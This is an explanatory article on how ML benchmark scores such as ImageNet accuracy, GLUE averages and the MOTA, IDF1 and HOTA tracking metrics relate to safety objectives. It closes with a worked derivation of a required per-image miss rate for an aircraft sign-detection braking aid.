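# Benchmarking machine-learning models for safety-critical systems

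## What a benchmark is for and what a safety-critical system needs

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, radiation therapy machines, train protection systems and car brakes. Engineers now build machine-learning models into many such systems, mostly because a model can do tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. A model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to a large set of examples. It takes an input, say one image, and returns an answer.

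Researchers usually compare models on academic benchmarks, which are fixed public datasets with a fixed task and scoring rule. Safety engineers start from the probability that a system hurts someone and work out from it what each part must do. A benchmark score doesn't measure that probability, and using the score to estimate it takes a good deal of work.

### The parts of a benchmark

The dataset of ImageNet, one of the best-known benchmarks in computer vision, consists of photographs, each labelled with the category of an object in it, such as "airplane". The task is to name the category in photographs that the model did not see in training. The metric is the share of these photographs for which the model names the correct category. Anyone can rank models by this share.

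*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) is a typical example of how such a ranking is used. It introduced a family of image classifiers and reported that the largest, EfficientNet-B7, named the right category for 84.3% of the photographs. An older model, GPipe, had reached the same accuracy with 557 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while EfficientNet-B7 had 66 million. Tan and Le could therefore claim equal accuracy from a model 8.4 times smaller. The claim is meaningful only because both groups used the same photographs and counted errors in the same way.

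Benchmarks are also cheap and safe to run. A test on stored images needs no vehicle and endangers nobody, and other laboratories can repeat it. Benchmark results have changed the direction of whole fields. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all earlier methods on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts that result as a turning point for computer vision. Good performance on ImageNet can also carry over to other image collections. Tan and Le retrained their networks on eight others, including collections of birds, cars, flowers and food, and beat the best published accuracy on five. The task in all eight, however, was still to name one category per photograph.

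The scores are also stable, within limits. When Tan and Le submitted EfficientNet-B7's answers on 100,000 further ImageNet photographs for scoring, the model got 84.33%, compared with 84.26% on the photographs that most papers use. However, both sets belong to the same benchmark. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that developers commonly split one body of data into training and test parts. The two parts then resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles what the model will meet in operation.

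### From hazard to requirement

Safety engineering instead begins with hazards, which are situations that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. The National Academies committee defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. No system is safe in an absolute sense, because that level depends on context. The committee gives the example of the same aircraft in commercial and military use.

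Engineers derive a safety objective from the tolerable risk. The objective is the highest acceptable probability of a hazardous event per hour, per flight or per other unit of use, and it is stricter for more severe events. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the European conditions for one category of vertical take-off aircraft limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours and minor failures to one in a thousand. Objectives this strict are realistic. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies committee translates into about 25,000 years of daily flying before one fatal accident.

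The engineers then list the ways the hazard could occur, estimate how likely and how severe each is, and choose safeguards. They write requirements for the whole system and divide the permitted risk among its parts, so that each component has a target. They test the components first and work up to the complete system. The evidence gathered during design applies only within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For a driving system, these might be freeways in daytime and good weather.

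A benchmark has no equivalent of the first steps of this procedure. Its users look for the highest score anyone can reach, and 84.3% was a good result in 2019 because other models scored lower. A safety engineer sets the required number before seeing any model, and may then find that no model on the list meets it, or that the third-best is more than good enough.

### A camera that triggers a brake

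In a car that brakes by itself when a camera image shows a pedestrian in its path, the *model* is the neural network that takes one image and returns a list of objects with their positions. The *machine-learning component* contains the model, the software that crops and rescales each image, the software that discards doubtful detections and joins the rest into tracks over several images, and the processor that runs all of this. The *system* is the whole car, including its brakes, its other sensors and the controller that determines when to brake.

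An error at one of these levels need not become an error at the next. If the model misses a pedestrian in a single image, the tracking software can fill the gap from the images before and after. If the component loses the pedestrian for a full second, a radar may still detect something solid ahead. Conversely, a model that finds every pedestrian is no use if the component delivers its answer too late for braking to help. The textbook chapter *Safety* concludes that nobody can assure safety by analysing the model alone, and it advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable part of a system they must make safe.

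The system-level criteria are what the car as a whole must do or avoid to pass. These criteria lead to three kinds of requirements for the component.

A functional criterion limits how often the component may give a wrong output that matters to the system. The last clause does most of the work. A pedestrian in the lane 20 metres ahead matters, and one behind a fence probably does not. A miss, that is, a real object that the model fails to report, can lead to a collision, while a false alarm can lead to hard braking in front of a lorry, so the two need separate limits. Kuwajima and colleagues, who worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, add that worst-case performance matters more than the average, and they sketch a specification with separate targets for different conditions. In their example the model should recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night, and the test data should contain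 60% day images and 40% night images. If pedestrians are equally common in both, the targets average out at 88%. A model that recognises 95% by day and 77.5% by night has the same average and fails at night. (The percentages are illustrative. A real brake would need much stricter ones.)

A robustness criterion limits how far performance may fall under stated changes to the input, such as rain, fog, low sun, a dirty lens or a sticker on a road sign. The changes must be stated because no test can check a requirement to cope with everything. The National Academies committee separates robustness from reliability, which is good performance under expected conditions, and from resilience, which is the ability to perform or recover when something unforeseen happens. It judges that machine-learning researchers have worked mainly on reliability, have lately started on robustness and have done little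 on resilience. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by disturbing an image from the specification more and more, and recording the largest disturbance up to which the model still answers correctly. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), a systems-engineering study, likewise calls for testers to search deliberately for inputs that break a safety assumption, whereas a static performance metric only averages over the inputs at hand.

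A timing criterion sets a deadline for the output and a limit on how often, if ever, the component may miss it. Tan and Le measured 3.1 seconds per image for EfficientNet-B7 on a single core of an Intel Xeon processor, and 19.0 seconds for GPipe. In 3.1 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 43 metres. A braking system would use different hardware, and the smaller EfficientNet-B1 needed only 0.098 seconds, but it scored more than five percentage points lower on ImageNet. An accuracy ranking alone doesn't include this trade-off between speed and accuracy. Tan and Le published times averaged over 20 runs, which is enough to compare two models. But whether a component meets its deadline depends on its slowest runs, and these are hard to infer from an average.

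Integration is the step at which engineers convert the trained model, place it on its target hardware and connect it to the rest of the system. Each part can change the behaviour measured earlier. The conversion may round the parameters, the processor may share its time with other programs, and the car's camera may sit lower than the one that recorded the training images. Engineers must therefore recheck the three kinds of criteria on the integrated component. The National Academies committee says that the academic literature, standards and engineering practice all offer little on how to evaluate machine learning at this stage or in later operation, although small changes in configuration or surroundings can have very large effects.

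### 97% and one in a billion

The National Academies report is a consensus study, funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that covers the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. In the summary, the National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of what it calls today's best-performing computer vision algorithm on ImageNet with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it describes as a common baseline for a safety-critical system. That baseline is equivalent to an accuracy of 99.9999999%. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

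The first number, from Tan and Le, is EfficientNet-B7's top-5 accuracy, not the share of photographs it got right. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true category is anywhere among the model's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the single best guess, is the 84.3% given above. A brake controller cannot act on five guesses at once, so the more relevant error rate is 15.7%, about five times the 3% implied by the contrast. The description "best-performing" also needs a caveat, because the result was six years old when the report appeared, and Tan and Le had left out of their comparison any model with extra training on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

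The summary gives no unit for the second number. Safety engineers generally use 10⁻⁹ to mean a probability per hour. The US aviation regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has engineers calculate an "average probability per flight hour", and in aviation the 10⁻⁹ figure applies only to catastrophic failures. In its first chapter, the committee gives a second version of the contrast, comparing a 5% error on ImageNet with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. It attributes the latter to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which also expresses the dangerous-failure rate per hour. That rate applies to the entire safety-related system, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, and engineers calculate it by adding the rates of all the parts in the chain.

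An ImageNet error rate is measured per image and describes the model alone. At ten images a second, a camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean 1,080 wrong answers an hour. Most would be harmless. How many would be dangerous depends on the road, the tracking software and the other sensors, none of which ImageNet contains. If all of them were dangerous, the gap would be far wider than the committee's numbers suggest. The choice of unit can also make the gap smaller. For safety functions that a plant needs at most once a year, the limits are per demand, and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists the strictest class as one dangerous failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. A 3% error rate is 300 to 3,000 times too high for that class, compared with 30 million times too high for 10⁻⁹ taken at face value.

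So the two percentages are not on the same scale, and an engineer could not use the difference between them. The committee's qualitative point still stands, because a classifier that is wrong on roughly one photograph in six is very far from anything a safety engineer would rely on by itself.

The committee's answer is that a system can reach a failure rate that its individual components cannot. Engineers might add fault detection, or radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for cases in which the camera fails. As an invented example, suppose the camera component misses one pedestrian in 100 and the radar misses one in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. If a common cause such as heavy rain degrades both sensors, the true rate will be higher. The committee also suggests that the machine-learning component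 estimate its own uncertainty for each input, so that the car can slow down when the uncertainty is high.

The National Academies committee describes several weaknesses in these safeguards. A detector that checks whether the car is still inside its operational design domain may depend on a camera and a model, in which case it will make errors too. A detector for unfamiliar objects relies on the assumption that the unfamiliar objects in its test data resemble those the car will encounter later, which nobody can check before deployment. The committee therefore presents building a safe system from unreliable parts as an unsolved engineering challenge. It also wants better components, with verified accuracy across the whole operational domain.

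The committee says that general performance metrics are "not generally sufficient for evaluating safety". This is an expert judgement rather than an experimental result. The committee's reason is that a benchmark is a set of data points for comparing models, whereas a safety metric has to track one operational variable or outcome while holding as many confounding factors as possible fixed. It asks for more benchmarks, but of a different design. Each would divide its task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each one. A model would pass if the risk, the product of harm and probability, stayed below a set limit even when the mix of scenarios changed.

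## What GLUE and object-tracking scores count

The scenario-based benchmarks that the National Academies committee asks for would need new scoring rules. Current rules condense thousands of answers into one number, and their formulas determine how much each kind of error affects that number. Two well-known examples, the language benchmark GLUE and the video object-tracking score MOTA, are simple enough to work through by hand.

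### Nine language tasks and one average

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) to encourage models that carry what they learn about language from one task to another.

| Dataset | What the model must decide | Metric | Test examples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation | 1,000 |
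| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | accuracy | 1,800 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | accuracy and F1 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1,400 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | accuracy and F1 | 391,000 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | accuracy, on familiar and on unfamiliar genres | 20,000 |
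| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | accuracy | 5,400 |
| RTE | whether one sentence implies another | accuracy | 3,000 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | accuracy | 146 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds). Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The two correlations for STS-B measure how well the model's ratings agree with human ratings, one in value and the other in rank order.

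Where a task has two metrics, the GLUE website averages them. It then ranks models by the average of their nine task scores, weighted equally. A model that scores 85 on every task has an overall score of 85. If its score on one task falls nine points to 76, its overall score falls one point, to (8 × 85 + 76) ÷ 9 = 84. The website also lists the nine task scores separately, so readers can still find the larger drop.

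Because GLUE weights its tasks equally, each example in a small test set counts for much more than one in a large test set. One wrong answer on WNLI lowers the total by about 0.08 points, while one on QQP lowers it by about 0.00003. The ratio of roughly 2,700 to 1 comes from the sizes of the test sets and doesn't reflect how much either error matters.

The scales also differ. About 68% of the MRPC pairs have the same meaning, so a program that always answers "same" gets an accuracy of 68 and an F1 of 81, which average to 74.5 for the task. Blind guessing on CoLA scores 0. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) quote an older objection to such averages from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. She wrote that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want at least 99%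 accuracy in classifying it as edible. An average of the two accuracies is hard to interpret because the same percentage means different things for each task.

By 2021 the best models had approached or passed human performance on all nine GLUE tasks, according to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). In 2019 the organisers of GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, asked other researchers for harder tasks. They had to reject most of the submissions because the language model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. Models then saturated the eight remaining tasks too. Researchers looking for shortcuts that models took had found that the same high-scoring models still failed simple test cases written to check the same skills.

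Evaluators now test language models on harder collections, such as the science questions of GPQA-Diamond or the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance for such tests and wrote in early 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". It has also started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, which developers cannot train on because they have never seen the questions, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the questions secret does not, however, solve the problem of averaging.

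### Overlapping boxes

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each thing it finds in an image and gives the box a class and a confidence. To score the detector, an evaluator pairs its boxes with boxes human annotators drew. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the benchmark requires at least 0.5, this counts as a correct detection. If it requires 0.75, the same box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as a miss. A box 10 pixels too far right would also score 0.6, even if only one of the two errors put the pedestrian outside the car's lane.

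Mean average precision (mAP) is calculated from these pairings. For one class of object, the evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and works down the list. At each position, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real objects found so far. A smoothing step replaces each precision with the highest value at that position or further down. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

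In a hypothetical test with four pedestrians, a detector's first, second and fourth most confident boxes are correct, its third is false, and it misses one pedestrian. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 after that. The area under this precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Adding a hundred false alarms at the bottom of the list would not change the area, because recall no longer rises there.

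A brake controller needs a single confidence cut-off rather than a ranked list of boxes. It acts on boxes above the cut-off and ignores those below, and two detectors with equal mAP can differ a lot at that point. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, object to confidence-ranked tracking scores on similar grounds, because such scores evaluate a selection of possible results instead of the final one. mAP also gives each class equal weight, as GLUE does with its tasks. With ten classes, a ten-point fall for either pedestrians or traffic cones lowers mAP by one point.

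### Three formulas for tracking

A tracker must also give the same identity number to the same object from one frame of video to the next. Since a workshop in 2006 the most common score for this has been multiple-object-tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) ÷ true boxes

An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives an object a different ID number from the one it had when the tracker last detected it. A perfect tracker scores 1. The score has no lower limit, because a tracker can produce any number of false alarms, and negative scores do occur.

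MOTA weights every error equally, but detection errors are far more common than identity switches. Luiten and colleagues looked at the ten best trackers on the MOT17 benchmark in April 2020 and found an average of about 99 misses and false alarms for every identity switch. Across 175 trackers, a version of MOTA without the switches explained more than 99% of the variation in the full score, so in practice MOTA measures detection. This is less of a defect for cars, because Luiten and colleagues say that a driver-assistance system has to find every pedestrian and avoid phantom ones, while correct identities over time may matter less.

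The way MOTA combines the two kinds of detection error is more worrying. Without identity switches, the formula is equivalent to recall × (2 − 1 ÷ precision). A tracker that finds 90% of the pedestrians scores 0 if half of its boxes are false, while one that finds only half of the pedestrians scores 0.44 if 90% of its boxes are correct. Luiten and colleagues argue that this leads researchers to favor precision over recall when tuning their trackers, and they report that precision was much higher than recall for all the trackers they compared. A developer who tunes a pedestrian tracker to rank higher on a MOTA leaderboard may therefore be reducing false alarms but missing more pedestrians. Whether that is acceptable depends on the vehicle, but the formula was fixed without reference to any particular vehicle.

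IDF1 emphasizes identity. The evaluator pairs whole tracks, each true track with at most one predicted track, to leave as few boxes as possible unmatched. Boxes that match within a pair are identity true positives (IDTP). The remaining true boxes are identity false negatives (IDFN), and the remaining predicted boxes are identity false positives (IDFP).

IDF1 = IDTP ÷ (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

A tracker earns a high IDF1 by following one person under one number for a long time, but detecting that person in more frames can lower the score. If a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames and the tracker loses them after 50, IDTP is 50, IDFN is 50 and IDF1 is 0.67. If the tracker instead finds the pedestrian again at once, but under a new number, the 50 extra boxes count as IDFP and the score drops to 0.50. Luiten and colleagues reasonably call this extremely counterproductive for autonomous driving.

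They designed HOTA (higher-order tracking accuracy) to balance the two concerns:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA, the detection part, is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, misses and false alarms. For AssA, the association part, the evaluator takes each correct box, finds all boxes in the video that have the same true identity or the same predicted identity as that box, and computes the share that have both. AssA is the mean of these shares over all correct boxes. The evaluator repeats the calculation at 19 overlap thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, and averages the results. HOTA is 0.50 for the pedestrian lost after 50 frames and 0.71 for the one found again under a new number, so the better result now gets the higher score.

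Luiten and colleagues also asked people to judge tracking results by eye, and HOTA agreed with these judgements better than MOTA or IDF1 did, particularly when the judges were researchers who work on tracking. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking systems, says a key strength of HOTA is that users can split it into its parts and examine each type of error. HOTA does seem the best of the three for research on tracking, but its agreement with researchers watching a video is not evidence about how well a vehicle using the tracker would brake.

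### Ten seconds without a pedestrian

In a hypothetical video at ten frames a second, 100 pedestrians cross the picture in nine frames each and one stays in view for 100 frames, which makes 1,000 true boxes. Tracker A loses each of the 100 crossing pedestrians for one frame, the fifth of nine, then picks them up again under the same ID number. Tracker B follows those 100 perfectly but never detects the other pedestrian. Neither tracker makes any other error, and all their boxes fit exactly.

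| | Tracker A: 100 misses of one frame | Tracker B: one miss of 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| IDF1 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| DetA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AssA | 0.901 | 1.00 |
| HOTA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Longest gap for any pedestrian | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during the longest gap of tracker A and 139 metres during that of tracker B.

MOTA is 1 − 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9 for both trackers. IDF1 is also equal, at 900 ÷ 950 = 0.947, because both have 900 identity true positives, 100 identity false negatives and no identity false positives. HOTA, however, is higher for tracker B, even though it misses one pedestrian for ten seconds. For tracker A, each pedestrian who appears briefly has eight correct boxes out of nine, so 800 correct boxes have an association share of 8/9. The 100 boxes of the pedestrian who appears for longer have a share of 1, and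 the mean is 0.901. For tracker B, every detected box belongs to a complete track, so the mean is 1. The pedestrian it never found has no correct boxes and is therefore left out of the association part. Luiten and colleagues note this property of their formula and give it as a reason for including the detection part, but that part is the same for both trackers.

The reversal doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose that misses are a tracker's only errors, that each object keeps one identity, and that the boxes fit exactly. Write N for the number of true boxes, M for the number of misses, nᵢ for the number of frames in which object i appears, and mᵢ for the number of these in which the tracker misses it. The definitions then give

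HOTA² = 1 − 2M/N + (1/N) × Σ mᵢ²/nᵢ

For a fixed total of misses, the last term is smallest when every pedestrian is missed in the same share of their frames. The term, and therefore HOTA, increases as the misses are concentrated on fewer pedestrians. Under these assumptions, IDF1 is (N − M) ÷ (N − M/2), which doesn't depend on how the misses are distributed.

Luiten and colleagues offer variants of HOTA, but none of the relevant ones ranks tracker B below tracker A. One variant penalises broken tracks, which lowers tracker A's score to 0.78 and leaves tracker B's at 0.95. Another lets users reduce the weight of each type of error. Both trackers have the same detection errors and tracker B has no association errors, so tracker B scores at least as well as tracker A under any weighting. The two tie if the user switches off the penalty for incomplete tracks. Many benchmarks also report how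 many objects a tracker mostly lost, which would be one for tracker B. Luiten and colleagues note that no benchmark ranks trackers by such counts, because each count covers a single type of error and is easy to game.

Either tracker could be the more dangerous. The pedestrian Tracker B never detects may be someone the car doesn't need to avoid, and although Tracker A's one-frame gaps are easier to fill, one could occur at a critical moment. To judge which is worse, an engineer would need to know where each pedestrian was, how fast the car was going and what the brake controller does with a gap. The formulas leave all of this out and count a pedestrian five metres ahead, one 80 metres away and a phantom as one box each. Other researchers have since proposed scores that weight each error by the hazard it creates.

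The formulas also don't measure duration, because they count frames rather than seconds. In an example from Luiten and colleagues, the same tracking with one identity switch has a MOTA of 0.99 at 40 frames per second and 0.90 at 4.

The most consequential omission is probably the correlation between errors, which occurs from frame to frame as well as between a camera and a radar. If a tracker misses 10% of all boxes and its misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is one in ten billion. If the cause of a miss, such as dark clothing at night, lasts for all ten frames, the chance is one in ten. MOTA is 0.90 in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to justify multiplying miss rates.

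The scores also don't measure how long the model took to answer. An evaluator compares each box with the frame it came from, however late the box arrives. In *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments*, Sela, Gog and colleagues (2022) instead compared the boxes with the scene at the moment the computation finished, and the MOTA of their largest model fell from 38.9 to 16.2 (on a scale of 100).

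### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

A critic could accept these formulas and still ask whether GLUE measures language understanding. Social scientists call this construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence for it. The test should cover the whole concept, not only the part that is easy to measure. Its scores should agree with some outside criterion and correlate with measures of related concepts but not with measures of unrelated ones.

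Raji and colleagues concentrate on coverage. GLUE's designers asked colleagues to propose tasks, received 30 proposals and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licences, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues conclude that the nine remaining tasks reflect what researchers found interesting at the time, not a theory of language. They add that the tasks leave out, for example, the proper handling of negation. (GLUE's diagnostic set of 1,100 examples does cover negation, but it doesn't count towards the average.) ImageNet has comparable gaps. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India, and the objects tend to sit in the centre of the picture. In a safety engineer's terms, these images define an operational design domain, which nobody chose and few vehicles operate in.

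*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a position paper by Raji and colleagues, bases its argument on how people built and used two benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl, also in a position paper, see much the same problems but think careful design can repair general benchmarks. They set four criteria: a valid test of the task, reliable labels, enough examples to detect real differences, and no reward for socially biased models. Raji and colleagues reply that no finite dataset, however large, can represent a general ability, and that benchmarks should go back to well-defined tasks in a known context. For safety-critical systems, Raji and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the engineer always has a particular task in a particular context.

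Bowman and Dahl's demand for enough examples matters more here than their optimism. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% and raising it from 98% to 98.1% both remove one error in twenty, but a test needs about a hundred times as many examples to detect the second improvement. Labels also limit what a test can measure. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples across several sentence-inference datasets are significantly ambiguous, so no one can use such data to check an error rate of one in a million.

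Later work supports the criticism with broader evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles that introduced or studied benchmarks for language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, the reviewers found these by screening more than 46,000 articles from six venues. *EvalSafetyGap* also reports that many published comparisons lack the uncertainty analysis needed for strong claims, and it warns against relying on benchmark results alone as assurance of safety. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes furthest, calling many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading".

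Direct measurements are rarer. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. For reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities, rankings often agreed as closely between concepts as within one, so the different labels may not correspond to different abilities. For what this field calls safety, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding social bias, rankings on benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias test, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

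Desai and colleagues note that two benchmarks may disagree because one is bad, or because they define the concept differently and both definitions are reasonable. Either way, for someone choosing a model, the label on a benchmark is weak evidence of what a high score will predict. Safety in this study also does not mean physical safety, and the study does not cover vehicles or machines.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), addresses the narrower problem of what the percentage refers to. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly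 80%, but its generalised accuracy is uncertain because the 100 questions are only a sample, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's own account of the work.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and split the variation in the results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A subset of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. These models were more consistent on each question in the task with word problems about small tables than in the task about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from question to question. The two tasks differ in much the same way as trackers A and B. Retrying can remove an intermittent error, but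 not one that occurs every time the system gets the same input.

Generalised accuracy is closer to what a safety engineer needs than benchmark accuracy, but it still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Accuracy across the operational design domain is a different quantity, and a confidence interval around a benchmark score contains it only by luck. Estimating it requires sampling inputs from that domain.

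### Comparing and certifying

Much of this criticism faults benchmarks for failing at something they were not built to do. Wang and colleagues built GLUE to encourage research on general language models. They did not expect results on its diagnostic set to reflect performance in applications, and recommended using the set to compare models. Bowman and Dahl similarly define a valid benchmark as one where a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task. By that standard, a benchmark needs to rank systems correctly, and how far they are from any safety objective is irrelevant. GLUE ranked models well for a while. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that BERT, a breakthrough in language modelling, first proved itself on GLUE, and they say they don't deny that such benchmarks are useful.

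This is a convincing defence against the charge that GLUE or MOTA cannot certify anything, because a benchmark shouldn't be faulted for failing to measure something it wasn't built to measure. The fault lies with people who use the scores to claim more. Raji and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which in January 2021 presented a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI", and they report that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. Benchmark builders can't prevent such misuse, although a name as broad as General Language Understanding Evaluation may encourage it.

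The defence is weaker for an engineer who wants only a shortlist. Benchmarks are meant for that kind of comparison, yet trackers A and B tie on MOTA and IDF1, while B scores higher on HOTA. A ranking is valid for the purpose reflected in the score's weights. If those weights differ enough from how serious each error is in the vehicle, the order of the models can be wrong as well as the gap between them. The example proves that this is possible, but finding out how often it happens requires testing real models.

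A benchmark's images and labels remain useful even where its score is not. An engineer can run both trackers on the same public video and record the longest tracking gap for each pedestrian within braking distance. This takes a few lines of code and is enough to distinguish tracker A from tracker B. Someone must first decide which pedestrians matter and how long a gap is acceptable, and the answers will vary by vehicle. NIST (2026) took a similar position on AI in general when it announced TEVV-Athlon, a testing and evaluation framework that users adapt to each application.

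## Deriving a model's required accuracy from a safety objective

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the full calculation from a safety objective to a required model score for one small aircraft system, a braking aid that detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The objective allows about one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations. By Pai's calculation, the neural network may miss the sign in up to one in ten individual images. That limit looks far too lenient, but whether it is depends mostly on one assumption about how the misses are spread.

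### The braking aid and its objective

The neural network classifies each image from the aircraft's forward-facing camera as containing a No Entry sign or not. Post-processing software confirms a sign once the network has detected it in enough images, and a controller then warns the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. Without a warning, a distracted crew might taxi the wrong way along a one-way taxiway or roll onto a road that crosses it.

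The pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing alert removes only a second layer of protection. Safety engineers class this as a minor failure, and the aviation guidance that Pai follows allows minor failures a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. This limit is lenient because of the crew's role, not because of the network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a similar detector, also classes its failures as minor as long as the pilot keeps full control. If the detector's output steered the aircraft autonomously, its developers would have to meet one of aviation's two strictest development assurance levels, which set how rigorous the development process must be.

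Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could cause it, to divide the permitted probability among the parts of the system. An earlier analysis of the same braking aid had assigned a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the machine-learning component failing to confirm a sign. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so the analysis halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which is the objective that Pai starts from.

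Giving such a probability to a neural network is a departure from normal practice. Aviation engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware, which wears out. Software gives the same output for the same input every time, so the guidance for it asks for a rigorous process and avoids failure rates. A trained network is just as repeatable. Pai's argument is that its inputs still vary from one taxi operation to the next. If each possible image x turns up with probability Pr(x), then

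probability of failure = Σ Pr(x), summed over all images x that the network gets wrong.

The chance in this formula comes from the airport, the weather and the light. The network itself contributes none, which will matter later.

### Twelve images and six detections

The post-processing software bases its decision on 12 consecutive answers from the network. Pai takes this number from the earlier analysis, and simple arithmetic shows roughly where it comes from. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. A pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. The system must detect a sign from 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for recognising it, and capturing 12 images in that time requires a rate of ten a second.

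The software confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order. It therefore tolerates six misses and fails at seven. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent of each other, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. For i = 7, there are 792 ways. With p = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, and their total probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Including the cases with eight or more misses raises the total only to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective.

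Pai works backward from a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to find p, which is about 0.124. This is the highest tolerable miss rate per image. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, or a recall of at least 0.9.

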